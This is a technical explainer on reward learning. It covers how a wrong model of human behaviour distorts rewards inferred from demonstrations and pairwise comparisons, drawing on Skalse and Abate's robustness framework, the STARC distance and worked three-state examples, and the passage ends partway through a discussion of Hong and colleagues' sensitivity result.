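# How a wrong model of the human distorts rewards inferred from comparisons and from demonstrations

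## Two kinds of evidence about a reward and the human model behind each

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm infers a person's goals from their behaviour or judgements. It expresses those goals as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour. Engineers can then train a system to collect as much reward as possible. The field exists because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. For example, there is no obvious formula for judging from a robot's sensor readings whether it has scrambled an egg well.

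Most work draws on two kinds of evidence, demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a record of the actions a person takes in an environment, such as a log of someone driving. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000. A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended learning from comparisons to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. Between half an hour and five hours of this work per task was enough to train simulated robots and Atari players, including on tasks that nobody could easily have demonstrated. Developers of language models later adopted this method under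 the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

To infer a reward from either kind of evidence, the algorithm needs a human model (also called a behavioural model), which is an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces the observed data. The models in common use can be written in one line of algebra, which is too simple to describe human behaviour fully. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Some misspecification, meaning a difference between the assumed human model and the process that really produced the data, is therefore always present. The practical questions are how far a given error distorts the inferred reward and whether the distortion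 is the same for demonstrations and comparisons.

### States, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ that scores each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay.

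Most of what follows uses a small example with three states. A person in $s_0$ can go straight to $s_2$, where the task ends, for a reward of 0.9. The person can also go through $s_1$, with a reward of 0 for the step into $s_1$ and 1 for the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$. Nothing is random, and the discount factor is 0.8.

A trajectory is a path through the states, with the actions taken. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

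$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The direct route has a return of 0.9. The detour has a return of $0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the direct route is better. Without discounting, the detour would be better, with a return of 1 compared to 0.9.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its quality is its expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$. Someone who goes straight with probability $p$ has an expected return of $0.9p + 0.8(1-p)$. Three more quantities describe how good things look from the middle of a task:

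- The value of a state is the expected return from there onwards under a policy: $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s]$.
- The Q-value is the same thing with the first action fixed: $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')]$.
- The advantage is the difference between them: $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

A star marks the versions for an optimal policy. In the example, $V^*(s_1) = 1$ and $V^*(s_0) = 0.9$. The detour has a Q-value of 0.8, so its optimal advantage is −0.1. An optimal advantage is never positive, because it compares an action's value with that of the best action.

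### Three models of a person who demonstrates

The oldest human model is optimality. It assumes the person only takes actions with the highest Q-value, so in the example they always go straight. The model rules out any detour that is worse than going straight, so an algorithm that relies on it has to infer from a single recorded detour that the detour was at least as good.

Real people slip, and the Boltzmann model allows for that. It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

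$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. Many papers call it the temperature, though strictly it is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person's choices get closer to optimal. In the example, the two Q-values differ by 0.1, so the person goes straight 52% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 73% with $\beta = 10$, and 99% with $\beta = 50$. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so we cannot tell from the data alone whether a person is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones.

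The last of the three is maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart developed. Here the person maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities in a state (zero for a fixed choice, highest for a uniform one) and $\alpha = 1/\beta$. The word "causal" means that the choice at each step may depend only on what has happened so far, and not on how later chance events turn out. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. It remains in use: *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to games with very large populations of players.

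The formula for the resulting choices looks just like the Boltzmann one, with a "soft" Q-value in place of $Q^*$:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

A Boltzmann person makes mistakes now but rates each action as if all their later choices would be perfect, while a maximum causal entropy person takes their own future randomness into account and values a state more if it has more ways forward. The two models agree in the three-state example because the only real choice is at $s_0$. If $s_1$ had a second action leading to $s_2$, also with a reward of 1, the Boltzmann person would still rate the actions at $s_0$ the same way. For the maximum causal entropy person, the soft value of $s_1$ would rise from 1 to $1 + (\log 2)/\beta$, which makes the detour the more likely choice if $\beta$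 is below about 5.5.

This may be a sensible description of people in some cases. Skalse and Abate defend it as a rough picture of bounded rationality, since someone who knows they make mistakes has reason to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. But an analyst who switches from one formula to the other is making a different substantive claim about people.

### The usual model of a person who compares

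For comparisons there is one dominant model. Call the two pieces of trajectory on show segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The probability that the person prefers $\sigma_1$ is a logistic function of the difference in summed reward:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[G(\sigma_1) - G(\sigma_2)]\big)}.$$

The person has a 50% chance of choosing either option when their returns are equal, and is nearly certain to choose the one with the higher return when the difference is large. The formula dates back to 1950s research on choice in psychology and economics, and it also converts the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings into a chance of winning. The algorithm fits a reward by searching for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

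Christiano and colleagues used the formula with $\beta = 1$. They did not discount, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when in a clip something good happens. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because real raters make some errors however obvious the right answer is. Under the plain logistic formula, the error rate would shrink towards zero as the gap in return grows.

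In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) list more than ten projects that rely on summed reward in this way, several of them on language models. They argue that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones.

For each model, the table gives the chance that a person chooses the direct route, or prefers it when shown both. Every row uses the same true reward.

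| Human model | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=1$, two exits from $s_1$ | $\beta=10$, two exits from $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, optimal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Demonstration, Boltzmann | 52% | 73% | 52% | 73% |
| Demonstration, maximum causal entropy | 52% | 73% | 39% | 61% |
| Comparison, discount 0.8 | 52% | 73% | 52% | 73% |
| Comparison, no discount | 48% | 27% | 48% | 27% |

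The optimality model has no $\beta$, so its row is constant. An algorithm is given only the percentages and must work backwards to the reward, and the reward it infers depends on which row it assumes is correct.

### Both are choices from a set

The Boltzmann rows for demonstrations and for discounted comparisons are identical, and this is no accident. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that both kinds of evidence, and several others such as switching a robot off, fit a single formula. The person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and each option corresponds to some trajectory with a return $G(c)$:

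$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, G(c'))}.$$

$\mathcal{C}$ contains the two trajectories on the screen for a comparison, and every trajectory the person could have produced for a demonstration. Only two trajectories exist in the three-state example, so one demonstration of the direct route gives the same information as one comparison in which the person chooses it.

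Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form. If all we know about a person is that their choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

In larger environments, the number of options the person chooses from makes a big difference. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot has to reach a goal and a rug is in the way. In their comparison, both paths end at the goal, but one crosses the rug. Choosing the path that avoids the rug rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of walking around the rug to the goal rules out many more reward functions, because the person also passed up all the paths that never reach the goal.

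A demonstration gets its extra information from alternatives that nobody showed the person. The algorithm has to assume what those alternatives were and that the person considered them. Jeon and colleagues note that the algorithm may be wrong about this implicit set of options because it is unobserved, which makes the inferred reward worse. In a comparison, the experimenter knows the options because they were shown on the screen. This is the first structural reason to expect a wrong human model to affect the two sources differently, though it does not show which is affected more overall.

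The single formula needs a correction when the environment is random. A person can choose an action but cannot choose how the dice fall, so they cannot pick a whole trajectory in advance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, therefore treat a demonstration as a sequence of choices among actions, one per state, using the soft Q-values above. Gleave and Toyer work out how the two views relate. If every action has a certain outcome and the starting state is fixed, maximum causal entropy reduces to a Boltzmann choice among whole trajectories. (Without discounting the match is exact. With it, the match holds for a modified likelihood that gives later actions less weight.)

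The whole-trajectory version goes wrong when transitions are random. In Gleave and Toyer's example, a person can take a longer path that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The whole-trajectory formula treats the lucky shortcut as an option the person can select, at a fixed penalty of $\log 2$. If the discount factor is low enough, the formula predicts that people will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

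### Which errors in a reward do harm

An inferred reward doesn't have to match the true reward numerically, as long as it leads to the same decisions, and reward functions that look quite different can do that. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves exactly which differences are harmless in this sense. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three changes turns the first into the second.

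**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the rewards in the example makes the routes worth 1.8 and 1.6, which doesn't change their order.

**Potential shaping** assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term for the starting state that is the same whatever the person does. If $\Phi(s_1) = 1$ and the potential is zero elsewhere, the rewards on the detour become 0.8 for entering $s_1$ and 0 for leaving it, instead of 0 and then 1. The return is 0.8 in both cases, even though the original reward function appears to describe someone who wants to get out of $s_1$ and the shaped one someone who wants to be there.

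**Redistribution over successor states** changes how an action's reward depends on the state it leads to, while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Suppose going straight led with equal probability to one of two end states, each with a reward of 0.9. Changing those rewards to 1.8 and 0 would leave every policy's expected return unchanged. Rewards for impossible transitions can also take any value.

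Any other change to the reward changes the ranking of at least some policies, even if it looks harmless. For example, adding 1 to the reward of each step before the task ends makes the one-step direct route worth 1.9 and the two-step detour worth 2.6, so the detour becomes the best policy. Adding the constant forever, including while the person sits in $s_2$, would not change the ranking, since that is a form of potential shaping. This matters particularly for comparisons, because if both clips always have the same length, a constant added to every step cancels out of the difference and the answers cannot reveal it. Christiano and colleagues note this and set the average of their learned rewards to zero by convention.

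The guarantee also holds only for the environment in question. If the coin in the redistribution example always landed tails, going straight would still earn 0.9 under the original reward but nothing under the altered one, so the altered reward would favor the detour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in one can produce any expected reward in the other.

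Agreement on which policies are optimal is a weaker standard than agreement on the ranking of all policies (the policy ordering). With a third route added from $s_0$ that ends the task at once for 0.5, the three routes are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. An algorithm might infer a reward that is correct except that leaving $s_1$ gives 0.25, so that the routes look to be worth 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Going straight is still optimal, and a perfect optimiser would do no harm with this reward. But training methods often stop short of the optimum, and one that ended on the second-best route under this reward would choose the 0.5 route over the 0.8 one. For this reason Skalse and colleagues think it prudent to ask for the whole ordering. Policy orderings can also differ by degrees, which the STARC distance measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

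Ordering the policies correctly takes more than ranking the routes correctly, because a policy can mix routes. Suppose the error is smaller, so that the inferred reward for leaving $s_1$ is 0.75 and the detour appears to be worth 0.6. The routes are then in the right order. But a policy that flips a coin between going straight and taking the third route has an expected return of 0.7, so the inferred reward ranks it above the detour even though it is actually worse.

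Skalse and colleagues worked out how much unlimited data can determine about the reward under each of the standard human models, assuming the model is right. Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, and this ambiguity is harmless in the same environment. Optimal demonstrations show which actions are best but little about how the rest compare, so they generally do not determine the policy ordering. Logistic comparisons of whole trajectories leave open only a restricted form of potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions. If people compare fragments of every length, including single steps against empty fragments, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition.

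Comparisons are so informative because people's answers are noisy. A person who never erred would rank the three routes the same way whether the detour was worth 0.8 or 0.6, so no number of answers could distinguish the two rewards. A logistic person with $\beta = 10$ prefers the direct route to the detour 73% of the time if the detour is worth 0.8, and 95% of the time if it is worth 0.6. The error rate therefore indicates the size of the gap in return. But the algorithm can infer that size only by trusting the exact shape of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Under the plain logistic model with $\beta = 10$, a 95% preference means a gap of about 0.3. Under the version that allows for 10% random answers, the preference rate approaches 95% as the gap grows but never reaches it.

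## A formal test of whether a wrong human model does harm

The results so far on how much data can determine about a reward assume a correct human model. In 2023 Skalse and Abate built a framework for studying wrong ones. They treat a human model as a function that takes a reward and returns the data a person with that reward would produce. The data might be a policy, or the probability of each answer to every possible comparison.

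The framework involves two such functions. The person produces data by a process $g$, while the learner (the algorithm that infers the reward) assumes a model $f$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees $g(R^*)$ and settles on a reward $R_H$ that would have produced the same data under its own model:

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The model is misspecified if $f$ and $g$ differ. The framework assumes unlimited data, so any error in $R_H$ comes from the model and not from a small sample.

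In the earlier three-state example, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.8. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 5$ but the learner assumes $\beta = 10$. The person goes straight 62% of the time, and the learner infers that the direct route is better by 0.05, which is half the real gap of 0.1 but still ranks the routes correctly. Now suppose the person compares the two routes without discounting, with $\beta = 10$, and the learner has the right $\beta$ but assumes a discount of 0.8. The person prefers the direct route only 27% of the time, so the learner wrongly concludes that the detour is better by 0.1. The framework separates errors that change only the size of the inferred gap from errors that change the order.

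### What a robust model has to do

To call an error harmless, we need a standard for when two rewards are close enough. Skalse and Abate use an equivalence relation, written $R_1 \equiv R_2$. Here it will mean that the two rewards have the same policy ordering, though the definition also works with weaker standards, such as having the same optimal policies. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$:

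1. if $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1 \equiv R_2$;
2. if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1 \equiv R_2$;
3. every dataset that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce from some reward;
4. $f$ and $g$ are not the same function.

Condition 1 is the point of the definition. It guarantees that whatever reward the learner settles on is equivalent to the true one.

Condition 2 requires the learner to succeed when its model is right, even though the test assumes that the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why with four rewards, A to D. A is equivalent to B and C is equivalent to D, but the two pairs are far apart. Under $f$, people with B behave identically to people with C, so the learner cannot tell from that behaviour which pair is right. Under $g$, people with A or B behave as $f$ predicts for A,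 and people with C or D behave as $f$ predicts for D. The learner therefore always ends up in the right pair, but it would be misleading to call this robustness, since $g$ merely happens never to produce the ambiguous behaviour.

Condition 3 rules out data that are impossible under the learner's model. If the model allows only deterministic policies and the person sometimes randomises, no reward fits, and the result depends on the algorithm's details. Some violations are mild. For example, a Boltzmann model assigns every action a positive probability, but if the person never takes one of them, most sensible algorithms will just infer that the action is very unlikely. Condition 4 only keeps us from calling a correct model "robust to misspecification".

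This is a worst-case test, so a single pair of rewards, however contrived, is enough to fail it. The test can be made less strict by considering only plausible rewards, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. If the true reward has a 95% probability of being in this plausible set, and the learner chooses a reward from the set whenever one fits, then passing the test on the set gives a guarantee that holds at least 95% of the time.

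### The central lemma

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing every reward with every other. Skalse and Abate's central lemma replaces this with something much easier. Suppose $f$ meets condition 2. Then $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ exactly when $g \neq f$ and

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for some } t \text{ with } t(R) \equiv R \text{ for every } R.$$

In other words, the person must behave just as the model predicts for somebody whose reward differs from theirs in a harmless way.

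To prove this, suppose first that $f$ is robust to $g$. For any reward $R$, condition 3 means that some reward produces the data $g(R)$ under $f$. Let $t(R)$ be one such reward, so that $f(t(R)) = g(R)$. Condition 1 then gives $t(R) \equiv R$, as required.

For the other direction, suppose $g(R) = f(t(R))$ with $t$ harmless, and suppose the learner finds a reward $R_1$ with $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Then $f(R_1) = f(t(R_2))$, so $R_1 \equiv t(R_2)$ by condition 2. Since $t(R_2) \equiv R_2$, we have $R_1 \equiv R_2$. Condition 3 also holds, because every dataset $g(R)$ is the dataset $f$ produces from $t(R)$.

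The lemma shows how to find every error a model tolerates by listing the harmless changes of reward, applying each one, and computing $f$ on the result. For the policy ordering, the only harmless changes are positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. Shaping and redistribution don't change a Boltzmann policy, and scaling has the same effect as changing $\beta$. Skalse and Abate use this to prove that Boltzmann demonstrations tolerate a wrong $\beta$ and no other error.

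It also follows that some models tolerate no error. If no harmless change of reward affects the data, then $f(t(R))$ always equals $f(R)$, so there is no different $g$ for $f$ to be robust to. To tolerate any error, a model must produce data that carry information the policy ordering doesn't depend on. In a later, longer treatment, Skalse and Abate suggest that less ambiguous models tend to be less robust. The lemma seems to imply the opposite, because more of the harmless changes alter a less ambiguous model's data, and each alteration is an error that the model tolerates.

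A companion result, the inheritance lemma, shows that if $f$ can explain all the data from $g$ but is not robust to it, then for any function $h$ that processes the data further, $h \circ f$ is not robust to $h \circ g$ either. This is because two inequivalent rewards that satisfy $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$ also satisfy $h(f(R_1)) = h(g(R_2))$. One proof about an intermediate quantity such as the Q-values therefore covers every human model that computes behaviour from it. Discarding the comparisons in which the error shows up does not solve the problem, because the wrong reward will still match the ones that remain.

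### Measuring how wrong the reward is

With an equivalence relation, a reward that misranks two nearly identical policies fails just as badly as one that reverses the whole ordering. In their 2024 paper Skalse and Abate replace the relation with a distance. Ordinary Euclidean distance will not do, because $R$ and $1000R$ are far apart but rank policies identically, while $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are very close but rank them in opposite orders. They use the STARC distance instead, which takes three steps to compute:

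1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it by potential shaping and redistribution, and take the smallest one (in Euclidean length).
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the same policy ordering, and 1 means the opposite ordering. Two rewards that have nothing to do with each other are roughly perpendicular after step 2, which puts them about 0.71 apart (half the square root of 2). A reward that ranks all policies equally has length zero after step 1, so it is exactly 0.5 away from any reward that does not. The distance also limits how much harm the wrong reward can do. If $\pi_2$ is at least as good as $\pi_1$ according to $R_H$, then moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ can lose at most

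$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R^*, R_H),$$

where $J$ is the expected return under the true reward and $U$ is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such move really is costly.

In the version of the example with three routes, worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one is 0.21 if the detour is worth 0.6 under the inferred reward. (The calculation counts only the steps on the three routes and the step of staying in $s_2$.) If the detour is worth 0.2, the distance is 0.49, almost the same as for a reward that ranks all policies equally, even though going straight is still the best policy. STARC is a demanding standard because it takes the whole ordering of policies into account.

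EPIC, the most widely used alternative distance, treats redistribution as a real difference between rewards. Two rewards that differ only by redistribution can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1, but essentially every human model of interest gives identical data for them. Under EPIC, all of these models would therefore fail the test, regardless of how the person behaved.

Under the graded definition, $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if conditions 1 and 2 hold with "$R_1 \equiv R_2$" replaced by "$d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$". The central lemma still holds for models that, when correct, determine the policy ordering exactly, such as the Boltzmann model. Such a model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if and only if $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some $t$ that moves no reward by more than $\epsilon$. For other models, the existence of such a $t$ guarantees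 only $2\epsilon$-robustness.

One consequence of the graded definition doesn't depend on the learner's model at all. Suppose people with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ produce the same data, so that $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. If $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$, some reward $R_3$ explains those data under $f$, and it must lie within $\epsilon$ of both. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(R_1, R_2) \le 2\epsilon.$$

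If a person would behave the same way under a reward and its exact opposite, no model of that person can be better than 0.5-robust. A learner could guarantee a distance of 0.5 without any data by choosing a reward that ranks all policies equally. Skalse and Abate's theorems on wrong discounts and wrong beliefs about the environment rely largely on this limit.

Because of the factor of two, a learner with a wrong model can end up with a smaller error than one with the correct model. The first might settle on an $R_3$ halfway between $R_1$ and $R_2$ and never be off by more than $\epsilon$, while the second might pick $R_1$ when the truth is $R_2$ and be off by nearly $2\epsilon$. Skalse and Abate call this "somewhat pathological". It cannot happen under the equivalence version, where a learner with a wrong model never recovers anything that one with the correct model would miss.

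### Comparisons of whole trajectories

The definitions apply to any data that can be computed from a reward, but Skalse and Abate's theorems about particular human models concern policies, and therefore demonstrations. In February 2025 Joar Skalse remarked that part of the extension to comparisons would be straightforward. In a deterministic environment, if people compare only trajectories that can occur, a wrong $\beta$ should be the only error in the usual logistic model that preserves the policy ordering. Skalse said the proof would closely follow the one for Boltzmann demonstrations but did not write it out, and he left a general analysis as an open problem. The argument below is a reconstruction from the lemma, not a published proof.

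Let $f$ return, for each pair of whole trajectories $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the log-odds that the person prefers $\xi_1$:

$$\log\frac{P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2)}{P(\xi_2 \succ \xi_1)} = \beta\,[G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2)].$$

Skalse and colleagues proved that these answers determine the reward up to the rewards of unreachable transitions and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. Both are harmless, so condition 2 holds and the lemma applies. It remains to see what each harmless change does to the answers:

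- Scaling the reward by $c$ multiplies all the log-odds by $c$, which is the same as changing $\beta$ to $c\beta$.
- Potential shaping changes the return of a whole trajectory by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is its starting state. If both trajectories start in the same state, this cancels.
- Redistribution has no effect. In a deterministic environment each action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions, which never appear in the comparisons.

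Every tolerated $g$ is therefore the same logistic model with a different $\beta$, as in the remark. But the argument depends on two assumptions.

One condition is that the trajectories start in the same state. If a task has several starting states and people compare trajectories across them, shaping adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each starting state. A person who irrationally prefers games that begin in a certain position would then mislead the learner about the reward, but not about the policy ordering, because a policy doesn't affect the starting state.

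The other assumption is that nothing is random. Suppose that going straight leads with equal probability to one of two end states, each truly worth 0.9, and that the person, swayed by luck, judges them to be worth 1.8 and 0. The learner will infer those values. This is a redistribution, so the policy ordering is still correct as long as the odds stay the same. In random environments, the logistic model is therefore also robust to people who overrate lucky outcomes, provided they underrate unlucky ones enough that the errors cancel on average.

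Noise gives the logistic model its slack. A learner that assumes error-free comparisons of trajectories fails condition 2, because people would give the same answers whether a detour was worth 0.8 or 0.6. The learner could instead ask people to choose between gambles over trajectories and assume that they always pick the gamble with the higher expected return. Another theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that, with one starting state and no randomness in the environment, these choices determine the policy ordering and nothing more. Such a model is correct if people are error-free, but it has no slack, so it tolerates no error.

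A model can fail the test without doing much harm. Suppose people follow the logistic model with $\beta = 10$ but answer at random 10% of the time, an error rate Christiano and colleagues allowed for, while the learner assumes that every answer follows the logistic model. For the three routes, the preference rates are 71% for direct over detour, 91% for detour over the third route, and 93% for direct over the third route. From these rates, the learner would infer reward gaps of 0.09, 0.23 and 0.26. The first two gaps add up to 0.32 instead of 0.26, so no reward fits all three rates and the model fails condition 3. With equal numbers of each comparison, a learner that looks for the best overall fit would infer gaps of about 0.08 and 0.21, compared with the true 0.1 and 0.3. The STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one is only about 0.01.

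The misfit is useful because it is a sign that the model is wrong. Boltzmann demonstrations never give such a sign. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action some probability is the Boltzmann policy of some reward, so a learner can fit a person's behavior perfectly even when its model of that person is badly wrong.

### Comparisons of short segments

In practice people usually compare short clips, and this changes the result. The next steps are again a derivation from the lemma. For a segment $\sigma$ of $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$, potential shaping changes the return to

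$$G(\sigma) + \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Two segments can end in different states even if they start in the same one, so the extra terms no longer cancel. Skalse and colleagues showed that if people compare segments of every length, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition. Condition 2 therefore holds, and each potential $\Phi$ gives another error that the model tolerates, besides a wrong $\beta$. The person may judge a segment by its return plus a bonus for how promising its last state is, minus a deduction for how promising its first state was. A learner that assumes people judge by return alone will then infer a shaped reward, which has the right policy ordering.

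In the three-state example, suppose the person gives $s_1$ a potential of 1 because the step out of it earns a reward of 1. The step into $s_1$ then seems to be worth 0.8 instead of 0, and the step out of it 0 instead of 1. The learner treats both numbers as the true rewards and still values the detour at 0.8. If people use the optimal value $V^*$ as the potential and the environment is deterministic, they judge by the discounted sum of optimal advantages, which is negative regret. So under these ideal conditions, a learner that assumes people judge by return can get the right policy ordering from people who judge by regret.

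However, the bonus and the deduction have to match. Suppose the person gives credit for a promising last state but forgets to deduct for a promising first state. If the learner sees only one-step clips and takes staying in $s_2$ as its zero point, it will value the step into $s_1$ at 0.8 and the step out at 1. This counts the same good prospect twice, so the detour appears to be worth $0.8 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6$ against the direct route's 0.9, which reverses their order.

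These guarantees also depend on having clips of many lengths. Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length. When all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the answers, but in the three-state example it can make the detour the best policy. The fixed-length model therefore fails condition 2 in that task, so it has no guarantee even when the human model is right.

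## Whether a small error in the human model means a small error in the reward

The central lemma identifies the errors that a human model tolerates completely, but few real errors are of that kind. Boltzmann demonstrations, for example, tolerate only a wrong $\beta$, and Skalse and Abate point out that data from people differ measurably from data simulated with the standard models. In practice, it matters more whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward. If it does, every improvement to the model of the person should improve the reward. Otherwise, better psychology may never make reward learning reliable, because no model of people will be perfect.

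In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the reward inferred from demonstrations, but that under certain assumptions the reward error stays small. They are optimistic overall. Skalse and Abate's 2024 work on sensitivity is much more pessimistic. The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of the error in the reward.

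### A tiny reward and its opposite

Skalse and Abate call the person's real behaviour $g$ a $\delta$-perturbation of the learner's model $f$ if, for every reward, the policies that $f$ and $g$ produce are within $\delta$ of each other. This distance can be the Euclidean distance between the action probabilities. They prove that a small $\delta$ guarantees a small STARC distance between the true reward and the inferred one exactly when $f$ turns rewards that are far apart into policies that are far apart.

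To see why this is necessary, suppose two very different rewards lead to almost the same policy under $f$, and people with either reward behave as $f$ predicts for the other. Everyone else behaves as $f$ predicts. Real behaviour is then close to the model for every reward, but the learner mistakes each of the two rewards for the other.

They then prove that no continuous model avoids this problem, however small $\delta$ is. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, as is true of the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. The theorem rules out any guarantee of a STARC distance below 1, the maximum, and therefore every useful guarantee.

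In the three-state example, suppose the direct route earns 0.001 and both steps of the detour earn 0. With $\beta = 10$, a Boltzmann person goes straight 50.25% of the time. If the direct route earns −0.001 instead, the person goes straight 49.75% of the time. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but a model error of half a percentage point is enough to make us infer one when the other is true. With rewards closer to zero, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

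Skalse and Abate accept that this example is not very worrying in itself, since people are unlikely to have such tiny rewards. But excluding rewards with small numbers does not help. Giving $s_1$ a potential of 100 adds 80 to the step into $s_1$ and subtracts 100 from the step out. The detour still has a return of $80 - 0.8 \times 100 = 0$, so behaviour does not change. Both rewards now contain large numbers but still have opposite orderings.

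A stricter exclusion does work for the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. It removes potential shaping and redistribution from each reward, as in the first step of the STARC calculation, and keeps only rewards for which the length of what remains lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. A standard compactness argument (not one that Skalse and Abate give) then shows that for any tolerated distance in the reward, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that a model error below $\delta$ keeps the inferred reward within that distance. For example, if the two routes always differ by at least 0.05, a Boltzmann person with $\beta = 10$ takes the better one at least 62% of the time, so a model error below 12 percentage points cannot reverse their order. The maximum is needed because very large rewards make choices almost certain, which hides how the worse routes compare.

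The minimum is hard to justify because a small reward gap and a small $\beta$ look the same in the data. A person who goes straight 50.25% of the time may have a gap of 0.001 and $\beta = 10$, or may be choosing carelessly with a gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.01$.

### A person built to mislead the learner

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$. The learner picks the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model of the human. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred and true $\theta$, and the model error is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

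A pessimistic theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model of the human and any dataset. In each case, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are the ones in the dataset. Yet the squared error in the reward the learner infers for this person is more than half the largest possible.

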